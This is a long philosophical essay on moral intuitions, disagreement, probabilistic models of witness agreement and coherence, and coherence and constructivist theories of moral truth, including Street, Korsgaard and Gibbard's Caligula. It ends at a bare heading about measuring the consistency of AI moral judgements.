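Bedke reports that philosophers still dispute which claim would undermine our intuitions, and he regards the question as unresolved. The candidates are that our intuitions are unlikely to be true, that we could easily have had different ones, and that the moral facts play no part in explaining why we have them. Selective debunking is more defensible than general debunking, at least where both sides accept the moral judgement it relies on. For example, almost everyone who reflects on the matter agrees that a person's suffering does not count for less just because they belong to another group, so an evolutionary explanation of the feeling that it does gives people an additional reason to distrust that feeling.

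### Disagreement between sincere people

Disagreement is a separate reason to doubt intuitions, because an intuition could be stable under every change of order and wording and still conflict with someone else's equally stable intuition. Disagreement is a particular problem for the idea that some moral principles are self-evident. If understanding a principle were enough to justify believing it, we would expect moral philosophers to agree about these principles after studying them for years, but they do not.

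Some of the disagreement is not fundamental. Two people may disagree about boiling lobsters alive only because one of them thinks that lobsters feel no pain. Others agree about what matters but not about how much. Anna and Ben could both accept that saving five people counts in favour of operating and that killing someone counts against it. Ross could accept this kind of disagreement easily, since he never claimed that the weights of the duties were self-evident. But whether the surgeon should operate depends on those weights, so his reply keeps the anchors while making them less useful.

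If intuitions are seemings, people who disagree in their judgements may still share their intuitions. Operating may seem wrong to Ben, as it does to Anna, even though he believes it is right. Their disagreement then does not count against their shared intuition, although they still have to decide how much weight to give it. Some experiments appear to show that intuitions themselves vary with age, sex, religion or social class, but Bedke cautions that it is hard to tell from people's answers whether they are reporting an intuition or a belief.

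Where intuitions really differ, Sinnott-Armstrong compares relying on one's own to picking a thermometer at random from a box of a hundred, some of which are known to be unreliable. Bedke thinks this overstates the problem, since people do not always have to stop trusting their eyes when someone else reports seeing something different. Much depends on whether the other person is equally well placed to judge. Audi and David Enoch suggest that the other person's failure to share an intuition may itself be evidence that they are not. That can be true in extreme cases, such as the random killer's. As a general policy, however, it would let Anna and Ben each dismiss the other because they disagree. To do so fairly, each would need evidence of the other's unreliability that did not depend on the disputed verdict.

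Agreement would not remove every doubt either. McMahan was impressed that students from very different cultures gave the same verdicts on the trolley and surgeon cases, although he admitted that this evidence is anecdotal. He also suggested that some of our deepest values have a biological basis. If they do, Street's argument would lead us to expect this agreement, and the students may agree because they share the same error.

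## What agreement adds to the probability of truth

To judge whether agreement like that of McMahan's students is a sign of truth, philosophers have mostly asked when agreement among witnesses is evidence for what they say. In C. I. Lewis's example, several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. Each report alone may do little to confirm the story. But witnesses giving false reports could have told any of a huge number of stories, so they would be very unlikely to all tell this one. Lewis concluded that agreement can make the story highly probable, provided that each report has some credibility to begin with.

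BonJour accepted all of this except the proviso. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherentism quotes his reply that Lewis's own example shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". He thought that as long as the reports are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation. Coherence could be evidence of moral truth without intuitive anchors if BonJour is right, but not if Lewis is.

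### Ten weak witnesses

Let A be a claim and E a witness's report that A is true. Let *a* be the probability that she makes this report if A is true, and *b* the probability that she makes it if A is false. Her report has individual credibility if, taken alone, it raises the probability of A:

P(A | E) > P(A).

This happens exactly when *a* is greater than *b*. By Bayes's theorem, the report multiplies the odds of A (the probability that A is true divided by the probability that it is false) by *a*/*b*.

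To combine several reports, we usually assume that they are conditionally independent. This means that once we fix whether A is true, one witness's report makes another's neither more nor less likely. The reports may still be correlated before we know whether A is true, because the witnesses are responding to the same fact. In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston (2021) writes that if his son reports a leak in the bathroom, he expects his daughter to report one too, though neither has influenced the other.

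Under conditional independence, the probability that *n* witnesses all report A is *a*ⁿ if A is true and *b*ⁿ if it is false. So

posterior odds = prior odds × (*a*/*b*)ⁿ.

Suppose A starts with a probability of 50%, *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4. One report raises the probability of A to 60%. Ten independent reports each multiply the odds by 1.5, for a total factor of about 58, and raise the probability to 98%. Lewis was right that weak witnesses can together provide strong evidence.

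If nine of the ten copied the first, there is really only one report, and the probability stays at 60%. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, cites Lewis's remark that otherwise unreliable reporters could serve the truth if they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement". Partial dependence weakens the effect of agreement but does not necessarily remove it.

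If *a* equals *b*, each report multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability stays at 50% however many witnesses agree. Huemer, who defends phenomenal conservatism, proved this for two witnesses in 1997 and took it to refute coherentism. Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who report different but related facts. So if reports are conditionally independent, weak foundationalists are right that agreement can strengthen credibility but can't create it.

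### Witnesses who share their reliability

Conditional independence is a strong assumption, and BonJour's claim can be true without it. Suppose there are ten suspects, each equally likely to have committed a crime, and several witnesses who are either all truthful or all liars. There is a 10% chance that they are truthful, in which case they all name the culprit, and a 90% chance that they are liars, in which case each picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random, without consulting the others. The table shows what happens as more of them name Smith.

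| Witnesses naming Smith | Probability of these reports if he is guilty | Probability if he is innocent | Probability that he is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1/81 = 0.011 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1/729 = 0.0012 | 90% |

One report leaves the probability of Smith's guilt at 10%, where it started. Two agreeing reports raise it to 50%, because liars would rarely pick the same person. So agreement can give reports credibility that none has by itself.

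The reports are not conditionally independent here. If Smith is guilty, the probability that the second witness names him is 10% before the first has spoken and 100% once the first has named him, because the first report shows that the witnesses are truthful. The reports are independent only if we also hold fixed whether the witnesses are liars. Lewis used a weaker notion of independence than the standard one, and the Stanford entry notes that this weaker notion is compatible with BonJour's claim.

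Huemer later withdrew his refutation. In *Weak Bayesian coherentism* (2007), he derived a general condition under which two sources without individual credibility can raise the probability of what they agree on. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, Huemer's summary of a 2011 paper, gives a necessary and sufficient condition:

P(E₂ | E₁ and A) > P(E₂ | E₁ and not-A).

The condition is that, given that the first witness has asserted A, the second is more likely to agree if A is true than if it is false. For Smith, the two probabilities are 100% and 11%. The condition still excludes copying, because a witness who copies will agree whether or not A is true.

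But the example depends on some unusual features, one of which is that the liars never name the culprit, even by luck. Poston describes a model of Olsson's in which unreliable witnesses name suspects at random, so they are sometimes right. If we keep the 10% chance that the witnesses are truthful, one report raises the probability of Smith's guilt to 19%, two raise it to 57% and three to 93%. Agreement still raises the probability a lot, but each report also has some credibility of its own. In this model a single report is worthless only if the witnesses are certain to be unreliable, and then their agreement is worthless too. In the original example, one report has no effect because the chance that the witness is truthful exactly balances the chance that she is avoiding the truth.

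The witnesses must also be reliable or unreliable together. If each independently had a 10% chance of being truthful, the probability that it was Smith would stay at 10% however many reports agreed. Tomoji Shogenji explains that as more witnesses agree, it becomes less likely that liars would all have chosen the same name, but it also becomes less likely that every witness is truthful, and these two effects cancel out.

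Finally, there must be several ways of being wrong. Suppose there are only two suspects, and the witnesses are equally likely to be all truthful or all liars. Liars can then name only the one innocent suspect, so the witnesses will agree either way, and their agreement leaves the probability at 50%. If the chance that they are truthful is 60%, the first report raises the probability to 60% and the rest add nothing. But suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the witnesses are always right and an 80% chance that each is right only 37.5% of the time. One report, or two that agree, leaves the probability at 50%, but three that agree raise it to 55%. So agreement can still raise the probability in some models with only two possible answers, though most of the surprise that Lewis and BonJour relied on is gone.

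Huemer also showed that if neither report affects the probability of A alone but together they support A, then the absence of both reports must also support A. In the example with ten suspects, the probability that Smith is guilty rises from 10% to 11% if neither witness names him. This is because the witnesses will often name two different people, which shows that they are liars, clears both of those people and leaves more suspicion on everyone else. Still, the result is a difficulty for coherentists, who would hardly want to say in general that two witnesses support a claim by not asserting it.

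Huemer avoids this result by redefining what it is for a report to lack credibility alone. He suggests that A should be no more probable when one witness asserts it and the other does not:

P(A | E₁ and not-E₂) = P(A).

Olsson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, objects that this departs from the way probability theorists normally represent a worthless report. He adds that a critic might call the defence incomplete, because nobody has shown that agreement must raise the probability of A under Huemer's two conditions. This does follow from the conditions, because given the first report, A is more probable with the second report than without it, and without it A keeps its initial probability.

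But the same step exposes a more serious problem. Once we have heard only the first witness, the probability of A is an average of its value if the second witness agrees, which is higher than it was before either report, and its value if she does not, which is unchanged. The first report alone therefore raises the probability of A, so it has individual credibility in the original sense, as Lewis said it must.

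### Does more coherence mean a higher probability of truth?

The more coherent of two sets of judgements isn't necessarily more likely to be true, even if each judgement has some credibility of its own. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that it may be less likely. Foot's distinction between injury and aid, for example, makes the organ and trolley verdicts more coherent by explaining them. But the verdicts and the distinction can all be true only if the verdicts are true, so the larger set cannot be more probable than the two verdicts alone.

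Olsson replies that we should instead compare how probable each set is given that someone believes or reports its members, since those beliefs or reports may be evidence. He and Luc Bovens showed that a larger and more coherent set can then be more probable than a smaller one, because the additional report can support the claims in the others.

Coherence is also hard to measure. On Lewis's definition, a set of claims is coherent if each is more probable given the rest. Olsson tests this on an imaginary town. All its students like parties and nobody else does, all its people in their eighties watch birds and nobody else does, and very few people are both students and in their eighties. Four claims are made about a murder suspect, namely that he is a student, likes parties, is in his eighties and watches birds. The set meets Lewis's definition, although the first two claims fit poorly with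 the last two.

Two well-known measures of coherence can give different results. One divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. The other, proposed by Shogenji, divides the probability that all are true by the product of their separate probabilities. If two witnesses name Smith from among the ten suspects, the first measure gives 1 and Shogenji's gives 10. If both say only that Smith, Jones or Brown did it, the results are 1 and 3.3. Olsson suggests that the first measures how fully the witnesses agree and the second how striking their agreement is. The results also differ for the murder suspect. If 10% of the town are students, 10% are in their eighties and 0.1% are both, the four claims score only 0.005 on the first measure but 10 on Shogenji's, the same as two witnesses who name Smith.

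Choosing a better measure would not solve the main problem. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and later Olsson, proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set is more likely to be true, other things being equal. Their proofs assume that:

- the reports are conditionally independent;
- each report has some individual credibility;
- the coherence of a set depends only on the probabilities of what the reports say, not on who makes them or how.

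The first two assumptions favour the coherentist, since they describe the conditions in which agreement should do most to raise the probability of truth. The proofs differ over what "other things being equal" means. Bovens and Hartmann compare sets with equally reliable witnesses and the same prior probability of being wholly true. Olsson holds fixed the initial probability that the witnesses are reliable but lets the prior probability of what they say vary.

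An invented example shows how the first proof works. Each set below contains three claims, and the prior probability that all three are true is 10%. The last two columns give this probability after three witnesses have each asserted one of the claims.

| | Prior probability that exactly one, exactly two or all three are false | If witnesses are twice as likely to assert a claim when it is true | If they are ten times as likely |
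|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 20%, 10%, 60% | 33% | 82% |
| Second set | 10%, 70%, 10% | 30% | 85% |

The first set is more probable if the witnesses are weak, and the second if they are strong. But a measure of coherence that looks only at the claims must rank the sets in the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. (Bovens and Hartmann's definition also rules out calling the sets equally coherent.)

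Olsson's proof uses two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. In his model, either both are truthful or both name suspects at random. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they are truthful. Their agreement raises a claim with a prior probability of 10% to 57%, and one with a prior probability of 50% to 59%. If the chance that they are truthful is 50%, the claims rise to 92% and 83% instead, which reverses their order. So if a measure rates one agreement as more coherent than the other, there will be some level of reliability at which the more coherent agreement leaves its claim less probable.

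Bovens and Hartmann (2005) conclude that coherence can only partly order sets. With the prior probability of joint truth held fixed, one set is no less coherent than another if it is at least as probable at every level of reliability. The two sets in the table can't be ranked. According to the Stanford entry, Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that higher coherence usually came with higher probability on nearly all the established measures, so coherence may still be a useful rule of thumb. Incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs, whatever measure one uses.

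Huemer rejects the assumption that coherence depends only on content. Two witnesses who independently assert A provide a kind of support that one witness asserting it twice does not, even though the content is the same. He also argues that other things are equal only if the corresponding claims in the two sets have the same prior probability. This would exclude the comparison in the table, where the average prior probability of a claim is 27% in the first set and 40% in the second. Olsson warns that if we hold more and more things fixed, coherence may lead to truth merely by definition. Huemer's condition seems a reasonable way to isolate the effect of coherence, but people who compare whole moral systems, as Anna and Ben do, can hardly expect the systems to meet it.

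### What kind of credibility do coherentists need?

Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, accepts that agreement makes a claim more probable only if the individual reports have some credibility, but denies that this refutes coherentism. He thinks that by a report with no credibility, BonJour meant one that leaves its claim with a probability of exactly 50%, whatever the probability was before. If the probability of Smith's guilt starts at 10%, a report that raises it to 50% is evidence against him, although it doesn't make his guilt more likely than not.

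This reading explains why BonJour's claim is tempting. Suppose each witness against Smith is independently as likely to lie as to tell the truth. One report raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 50%, and two raise it to 90%, because a liar could have named any of nine innocent people. Each witness therefore has some credibility, even though a 50% chance of lying sounds like none. Even BonJour's habitual liars can sometimes provide good evidence. If each witness has only a 20% chance of being truthful, one report raises the probability of Smith's guilt to just 20%, but five raise it to about 86%. If each witness's chance of being truthful is below 10%, however, every additional report against Smith makes his guilt less likely.

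Roche then argues that individual credibility is not the same as justification. He adapts BonJour's example of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who finds himself believing that the President is in New York. Norman has no evidence for this belief and no idea that he is clairvoyant. Since he is reliable, his having the belief makes it more probable that the President is there. But a coherentist will say that Norman is not justified in believing it, because nothing else he believes supports it. In *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, a later version of the argument, Roche uses the distinction between credibility and justification to separate coherentists from weak foundationalists. Both can accept that a belief has individual credibility, but only weak foundationalists hold that some beliefs have a little justification that does not depend on other beliefs.

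Roche's distinction saves coherentism as a theory of justification, but it concedes the main point about evidence, which is that coherence is a sign of truth only if people's beliefs are already connected with the truth in some way, whether or not that connection counts as justification. A moral judgement with such a connection might not be an anchor in the full sense, because the person who makes it may have no justification for it until she fits it together with her other beliefs. Its connection with the truth would still have to come from something other than coherence.

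Poston proposes instead that coherence can give reports a relevance they did not have before. He once saw an odd shadow in his young son's room at night and thought nothing of it. Then his son said something like "snake" while playing, and a few days later his daughter said there was a snake. His children often played make-believe about animals, so Poston says none of these events alone changed his confidence that there was a snake in the house. Together they made him search the room, where he found a snake. In his view, Huemer's proof shows that the reports must be relevant once they have raised the probability of the claim, but not that they must have been relevant before he noticed that they fitted together.

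Critics reply that an ideal reasoner might already have become very slightly more confident that there was a snake after hearing the toddler's playful remark. Poston compares his case with someone who assumes that a coin is fair and then sees 723 heads in 1,000 tosses. If she gave zero probability to the coin being biased, the ordinary rule for updating on evidence could never make her suspicious, yet she obviously should be. He suggests that she should revise her starting assumptions, and that a striking agreement between reports can require the same. This is a plausible account of how people reason. But if they should have given bias some probability from the start, then each toss was already slightly relevant, and the coin is not an example of coherence creating credibility.

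Poston also offers a model that needs no such revision. It includes a separate statement, C, that the evidence is coherent. If C is false, a report doesn't change the probability of the claim, but two reports together with C raise it. He acknowledges that his conditions don't guarantee this increase, because coherence lowers the probability in other models that satisfy them. He also had to leave C undefined and allow it to be true even when neither report has occurred.

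Another limit of Poston's model is that, like Huemer's revised definition, it contains individual credibility in Lewis's sense. If we add up the cases in which C is true and those in which it is false, the first report alone raises the claim's probability from 50% to 66%, and the second alone raises it to 90%. The reports lack credibility only if hearing one includes learning that it does not cohere with the other, which someone still waiting for the second witness has not learned.

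A coherentist might instead reject this use of probability. Poston explores this option in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (2021), using a computer model by the philosopher Paul Thagard that selects claims according to how well they explain one another. But Thagard's theory gives observation reports some acceptability of their own, so the Stanford entry classes it as weak foundationalism. According to Syndicate's symposium on his book *Reason and Explanation*, Poston, himself a coherentist, similarly holds that believing something gives it some initial merit, and that coherence could not raise its probability otherwise. For moral beliefs, this again raises Brandt's objection that a person's confidence in a belief may have nothing to do with its credibility.

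### Moral judgements as witnesses

Moral judgements that support one another usually say different things. James Van Cleve has complained that witnesses who all assert the same sentence are therefore a poor model of coherence. But the calculation can easily be extended to different judgements. Suppose the organ verdict and the verdict about framing an innocent man each start with a 50% probability of being true. Because one principle would explain both, suppose there is a 40% chance that both are true, a 40% chance that neither is, and a 10% chance for each verdict that it alone is true. If Anna's intuitions are as reliable as the ten weak witnesses, her intuition about the surgeon alone raises the probability of the organ verdict to 60%. Adding her intuition about the innocent man raises it to 66%. If she is equally likely to have these intuitions whether or not the verdicts are true, the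 probability of the organ verdict stays at 50%, however well the principle connects it with the other verdict.

Conditional independence is much less plausible for moral judgements than for witnesses who have never met. People who share a religion, a legal system or an upbringing may agree because they learned the same things, and all of Anna's judgements come from the same person. Even a small chance of a common source makes agreement much weaker evidence. If there is a 1% chance that the ten weak witnesses all got their verdict from a single source no more reliable than one of them, their unanimous agreement raises the probability to 74% instead of 98%. A 10% chance lowers this to 62%. Ten independent witnesses of this quality would rarely be unanimous, so unanimity is a reason to suspect that they are not independent.

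Reflective equilibrium creates another kind of dependence. A person who has revised her judgements until they agree resembles Lewis's reporters who adjusted their stories. She may have had good reasons for each revision, but she would have reached agreement whichever judgements she had given up, so the agreement among her final judgements is weak evidence for them. It would be stronger evidence if she had made the judgements separately, before she looked for a principle, and they had needed very little adjustment.

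Moral questions also often have only two answers. Either the surgeon may operate or he may not, so someone who is wrong about this can be wrong in only one way. This weakens Roche's defence for moral judgements. He suggests that a fair test of coherence should start from ignorance about whether a person's ways of forming beliefs are reliable, and that we might represent this ignorance by treating reliability and unreliability as equally likely. This gives each belief some individual credibility when there are ten possible answers, but none when there are two equally likely ones, and agreement then leaves both answers at 50%.

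Agreement about reasons could be more informative. Duddy (2014), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, shows that the results against BonJour do not apply when witnesses agree on incidental details. If two people who had never discussed the surgeon both arrived at Foot's distinction between injury and aid, with the same exceptions, coincidence would be harder to believe than if both had just answered "no". McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, argues that a witness who reports something improbable sometimes loses credibility, and that agreement with another independent witness can "give back" some of it. An unpopular moral view might gain credibility in the same way if people from unconnected traditions reached it separately. But people may also arrive at the same detailed principle because they have similar emotions or habits of reasoning, and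 that would not show that the principle is true.

These calculations all depend on *a* and *b*, the probabilities that people would judge an act wrong if it were wrong and if it were not. We can check a crime witness's past reports against other evidence, but, as Street pointed out, we can test moral judgements only against other moral judgements. Many philosophers also think that basic moral principles, if true, could not have been false, so it is unclear what people would have judged if those principles had been false. We can instead treat *a* and *b* as measures of reasonable confidence, but a person who doubts that moral judgements are connected with moral truth will set them equal. If Street is right that selection shaped our judgements without regard to independent moral truths, a realist has no reason to set *a* higher. Someone who thinks that evolution has positively misled us on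 some question, such as how much strangers matter, should set *a* lower than *b*. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.6, agreement among ten independent people that an act is wrong lowers the probability that it is wrong from 50% to about 2%.

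## Could coherence make moral judgements true?

The comparison with witnesses assumes that there is a fact for them to report. Smith either committed the crime or did not, whatever anyone says. But if moral truth depends on what people believe or value, coherence could make moral judgements true, not just indicate which ones are true. Anna's intuition about the surgeon would then not be a report of anything outside her, so it would be a mistake to ask how reliable it is as a report.

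### Coherence theories of moral truth

A coherence theory of truth says that a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of propositions. Most defenders have applied this to every subject, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* also discusses the narrower view that only some kinds of truth consist in coherence. The American philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that moral truth is one of them. He argued that we can test scientific claims against "the independent course of observable nature" but moral claims only against our own moral standards, and concluded that a coherence theory is "the lot of ethics".

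Quine's observation is about how we test moral claims, and it does not show that passing those tests is all that makes them true. Nobody can now find out how many sentences Jane Austen wrote on a particular day in 1807, yet most people think there is a right answer. Quine's argument also needs the claim that there are no moral facts that coherent judgements could fail to match. This is more plausible for morality than for the past, but a moral realist will reject it.

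Dorsey (2006), in *A Coherence Theory of Truth in Ethics*, works out what Quine's suggestion would involve. He first constructs a formally correct truth predicate, a rule for when "true" applies to a moral claim. Sceptics had doubted that a coherence theory could supply one. He then argues that accepting the theory would not make moral inquiry absurd, in principle or in practice.

A theory of this kind has to define coherence as something stronger than consistency. If the specified set contains nothing that bears on the surgeon, then "he may operate" and "he may not operate" are each consistent with it, but they can't both be true. Coherence theorists therefore usually require that, for a proposition to be true, the set must entail it, or the set and the proposition must explain and support each other.

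The theory also has to specify which set of propositions a true judgement must cohere with. It might be the largest consistent set that people now believe, or the set that people like us would believe once inquiry had gone as far as it could. In either case, some moral questions may have no true answer, because the set may support neither side. A third choice is the set that an omniscient being would believe, but this is little help in ethics. If the truth that the surgeon may not operate explains why such a being believes it, something other than coherence has made it true.

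Bertrand Russell objected in 1907 that any falsehood coheres with some set of propositions. "Jane Austen was hanged for murder", for example, fits into a suitable fiction. Coherence theorists reply that truth requires coherence with a set of propositions that somebody believes, and nobody believes that fiction. This reply is weaker in ethics, because people like Ben do believe the rival set.

### Constructivism, and Rawls's neutrality

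Constructivists also deny that moral truth is independent of us, but unlike coherence theorists, they start from valuing rather than believing. According to Schwartz and Velasco (2019), constructivism's core idea is that our practical commitments as agents make normative claims true. Constructivists ask whether a moral claim follows from the standpoint of someone who cares about some things and tries to act accordingly, rather than whether it fits a system of beliefs.

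Some constructivists make no claim about truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes a normative version, on which we ought to accept the moral principles people would agree to in an idealised process of deliberation. One could choose principles this way without holding any view about what moral truth is.

Rawls's position is hard to place because it changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reflective equilibrium notes that in 1974 he called the method "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. His Kantian constructivism of 1980 went further, holding that there are no moral facts apart from the procedure of constructing principles of justice. Yet according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, he came to this view while looking for a basis for just institutions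 that would not depend on deep metaphysical disputes. His later political constructivism is deliberately neutral about those disputes. So using Rawls's method, or even his original position, does not commit someone to a view on whether coherence makes moral judgements true.

### Street's version

Street's evolutionary argument led her to give up moral realism, and she defends constructivism in its place. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) defines the view in terms of the practical standpoint and rejects the usual definition in terms of a procedure. The practical standpoint is that of any creature that takes some things to be good or bad, required or optional. Her account covers all reasons for action, not just moral ones.

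Guardo quotes her definition in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. On this definition, slightly simplified, a fact is a reason for someone to act when the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. The standards of scrutiny come from what valuing involves. For example, a person who sees no reason at all to take the only means to an end does not really value that end.

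On this account people can still be wrong about their reasons. Suppose a surgeon, exhausted and with five patients dying, becomes convinced that he should cut up the young man. If nearly everything else he values, including his patients' trust and his promise never to operate without consent, counts against this, then his conviction is false. Its failure to survive scrutiny from his own standpoint is what makes it false. When Anna and Ben revise their judgements until they agree, most defenders of reflective equilibrium would say that they are trying to justify those judgements, and Street would add that they are working out what is true about their own reasons.

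### The coherent Caligula

The hardest test for such views is the American philosopher Allan Gibbard's imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who values the suffering of others and makes no mistakes. He knows all the relevant facts, his values don't conflict, and nothing else he cares about gives him a reason to stop. Kelly and McGrath's random killer raised the question of whether a monstrous belief could be reasonable, while Caligula raises the question of whether one could be true.

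A coherence theory that uses the beliefs of a whole society can imply that a lone Caligula's approval of torture is false, but not if everyone in the society is a Caligula. On Street's view, even a lone Caligula has conclusive reason to torture people for fun if he is fully coherent.

Street accepts this result. She is a Humean constructivist, who thinks a person's reasons depend on the values that person happens to start with. Humans have similar reasons because they share a nature and live in similar circumstances, but nothing guarantees that every possible agent would have those reasons. The real Caligula may well have had values that his cruelty violated. Even if he was coherent, everyone else had excellent reasons to stop him.

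Street cannot say that a coherent Caligula makes a mistake when he tortures someone. Many people think that his victim's pain is a reason for him to stop whether or not he cares about it. A Humean could reply that torture is still wrong, but that Caligula has no reason to avoid doing wrong. She would then need a separate account of moral truth, because her account of reasons doesn't explain what makes torture wrong. Maclure, who defends a form of Humean constructivism, adds "historical intersubjectivity", the role of people's shared history in the development of morality. This could explain why Caligula violates our morality, but not why he should care about that.

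### Does valuing anything commit Caligula to more?

Kantian constructivists deny that he could be fully coherent. The best-known argument is by the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Caligula acts for reasons, so he must see himself as someone who reflects on his desires and decides which to act on.
2. His desires give him reasons only because he endorses them on reflection.
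3. So he must value his own humanity, meaning his capacity to reflect and to set himself ends.
4. Other people have the same capacity.
5. So he must value their humanity too, which he cannot do while torturing them for fun.

If this argument works, the wrongness of torture follows from every standpoint, and coherence establishes it without intuition. The final step is the most doubtful. Caligula might value his humanity because it is his, and recognise that his victims have the same reason to value theirs. Korsgaard replies that reasons are essentially public, so if his humanity gives others reasons, theirs must give him reasons too. Caligula could answer that he never claimed his humanity gives anyone else a reason. David Enoch objects to an earlier step, asking why anyone should care about meeting the standards for being an agent. Street objects that nothing substantive about how to live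 follows merely from the fact that a creature values something.

### Whose standpoint counts?

A constructivist can also exclude Caligula by saying that his standpoint does not determine moral truth. Ryan (2000), in *Coherentist Naturalism in Ethics*, holds that what is right is whatever satisfies the largest and most coherent set of a society's values, counting only altruistic values. Rawls's procedure treats people as free and equal. Either restriction rules out the standpoint of a man who delights in torture.

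The restriction is hard to justify. A purely formal requirement, such as being consistent and well informed, does not exclude Caligula, because he meets it by stipulation. A requirement that does exclude him, such as altruism or respect for others as equals, is itself a moral standard. Whoever imposes it has already judged that concern for others matters more than enjoyment of their pain. Critics make a similar complaint about Rawls. According to E-International Relations' *Constructivism in Practical Philosophy*, a standard criticism is that he smuggles presuppositions into the original position so that it will lead to liberal democratic conclusions.

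One might answer that the judgement behind the restriction is also true because it follows from a suitable standpoint. If that standpoint is ours, Caligula can defend the opposite restriction by appealing to his own. If it is the standpoint of decent people, we are again relying on a moral standard. Ryan instead treats the restriction as part of what "right" means. He argues that we could not make sense of someone who called an act right while admitting that it violated every moral value we share. That may be so, but a definition of "right" gives Caligula no reason to do what is right.

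Street calls a view restricted when it takes some normative judgements as correct and constructs others from them. Such a view can help people who already agree that citizens are free and equal work out what principles of justice follow. But it can't explain all moral truth by construction, because the judgements it starts from, if true, are true for some other reason.

### Two coherent systems, both true

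The existence of many coherent systems is a worse problem for a coherence theory of truth than for coherentism about justification. Two people can't both be right if one says the surgeon may operate and the other says he may not. Yet if Anna's and Ben's systems are equally coherent, and truth depends only on coherence, both judgements seem to be true.

The usual reply is that moral judgements are true only relative to a standpoint. Someone in London who says it is noon does not contradict someone in New York who says, at the same moment, that it is morning. Similarly, "the surgeon may not operate" might be true relative to Anna's standpoint and false relative to Ben's. This removes the contradiction, but it seems to remove the disagreement too. When Anna argues with Ben, she takes herself to be denying what he says, not describing what follows from her own values.

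In Street's version, by contrast, the standpoint that matters is the agent's, so what the surgeon has most reason to do depends on the surgeon's values, not on Anna's or Ben's. If Anna and Ben are arguing about that, they really disagree, and at most one of them is right. But if the surgeon cares only about saving the greater number, Ben is right, and Anna's reflections about injury and aid are irrelevant. Anna could say that she was asking what she would have reason to do in the surgeon's place. Ben could ask the same about himself, and they could give opposite answers without contradicting each other.

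Guardo discusses the worry that relativity makes constructivism itself trivial. If all judgements about reasons are true only relative to a standpoint, and constructivism is such a judgement, then realists can say that it is false relative to theirs. Street answers that her evolutionary argument shows that constructivism follows from every possible standpoint. Guardo replies that this claim conflicts with Street's constructivism about reasons for belief. Her evolutionary argument assumes, for instance, that we should choose between scientific explanations by their simplicity, clarity and explanatory power. Someone with sufficiently unusual standards of belief might have no reason to do so, and the argument would not work for that person. Guardo does not regard this as a serious problem, because actual realists accept those standards.

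### De Maagt on objectivity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sem de Maagt among the critics who charge that reflective equilibrium leads to relativism. His argument depends on a distinction between minimal and maximal objectivity. Moral beliefs are minimally objective if a person can be wrong about them. They are maximally objective if she can be wrong even when they cohere with everything else she believes. Realists understand maximal objectivity in terms of independent moral facts, and Kantian constructivists in terms of a standpoint that every agent must adopt.

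De Maagt grants that reflective equilibrium provides minimal objectivity, since a person may find that her other beliefs count against one of her moral judgements, but he denies that it can provide maximal objectivity. People disagree about background theories as well as cases, so they are unlikely to converge on one equilibrium, and the method gives them no way to choose between the equilibria they reach. Even if they did converge, it would remain unclear why coherence should matter. He asks, for example, why coherent homophobia should be better justified than incoherent homophobia.

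Kelly and McGrath considered admitting only starting judgements that already have some support, but De Maagt thinks this repair brings back intuitionism. Scanlon instead makes the question of which judgements are reasonable part of the search for equilibrium. De Maagt replies that people also disagree about which judgements are reasonable. Crude utilitarians may trust detached calculation, virtue ethicists trust people who are deeply involved in the practice, and contractualists such as Scanlon trust impartial reflection. And if every dispute about method becomes part of the method, reflective equilibrium is hard to distinguish from thinking about ethics in general. De Maagt concludes that the method leads either to relativism or to disguised intuitionism. He does not reject the method outright, but recommends that its defenders take arguments like Korsgaard's more seriously.

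His argument is strongest against people who want maximal objectivity from coherence alone. Weak foundationalists can accept that their view is a modest form of intuitionism, and Street can accept relativity. A realist can deny that failure to converge shows anything about moral truth, since some people may be wrong. But she then has to explain how anyone could tell which people are wrong.

### Do constructivists need anchors?

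Even for a constructivist, coherence cannot produce moral truth without some starting evaluations. A creature that valued nothing would have no standpoint from which anything could follow. For Street, a person's reasons come from her starting evaluations, so people who start with different evaluations can have different reasons. A Kantian needs fewer starting evaluations, because Korsgaard's argument is meant to work whatever Caligula values.

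These starting evaluations differ from intuitive anchors as a realist understands them. For a realist, an intuition is evidence of an independent moral fact, as a witness's report is evidence of a crime that happened whether or not she reports it. On Street's view, a person's concern for her patients is part of what makes it true that she has a reason to protect them. She does not need to show that this concern is a reliable guide to an independent moral fact, because there is no such fact.

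She may still need evidence about what she values. People misjudge their own values, and a strong reaction to a case can reveal a commitment they have never put into words, much as McMahan thinks intuitions express deeper values. If Ben says that only numbers matter but cannot bring himself to accept what the surgeon would do, his reluctance is some evidence about his standpoint. It supports the conclusion that he would have reason not to operate, but only if it reflects one of his values rather than, say, a fear of blood.

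## How the consistency of AI moral judgements is measured

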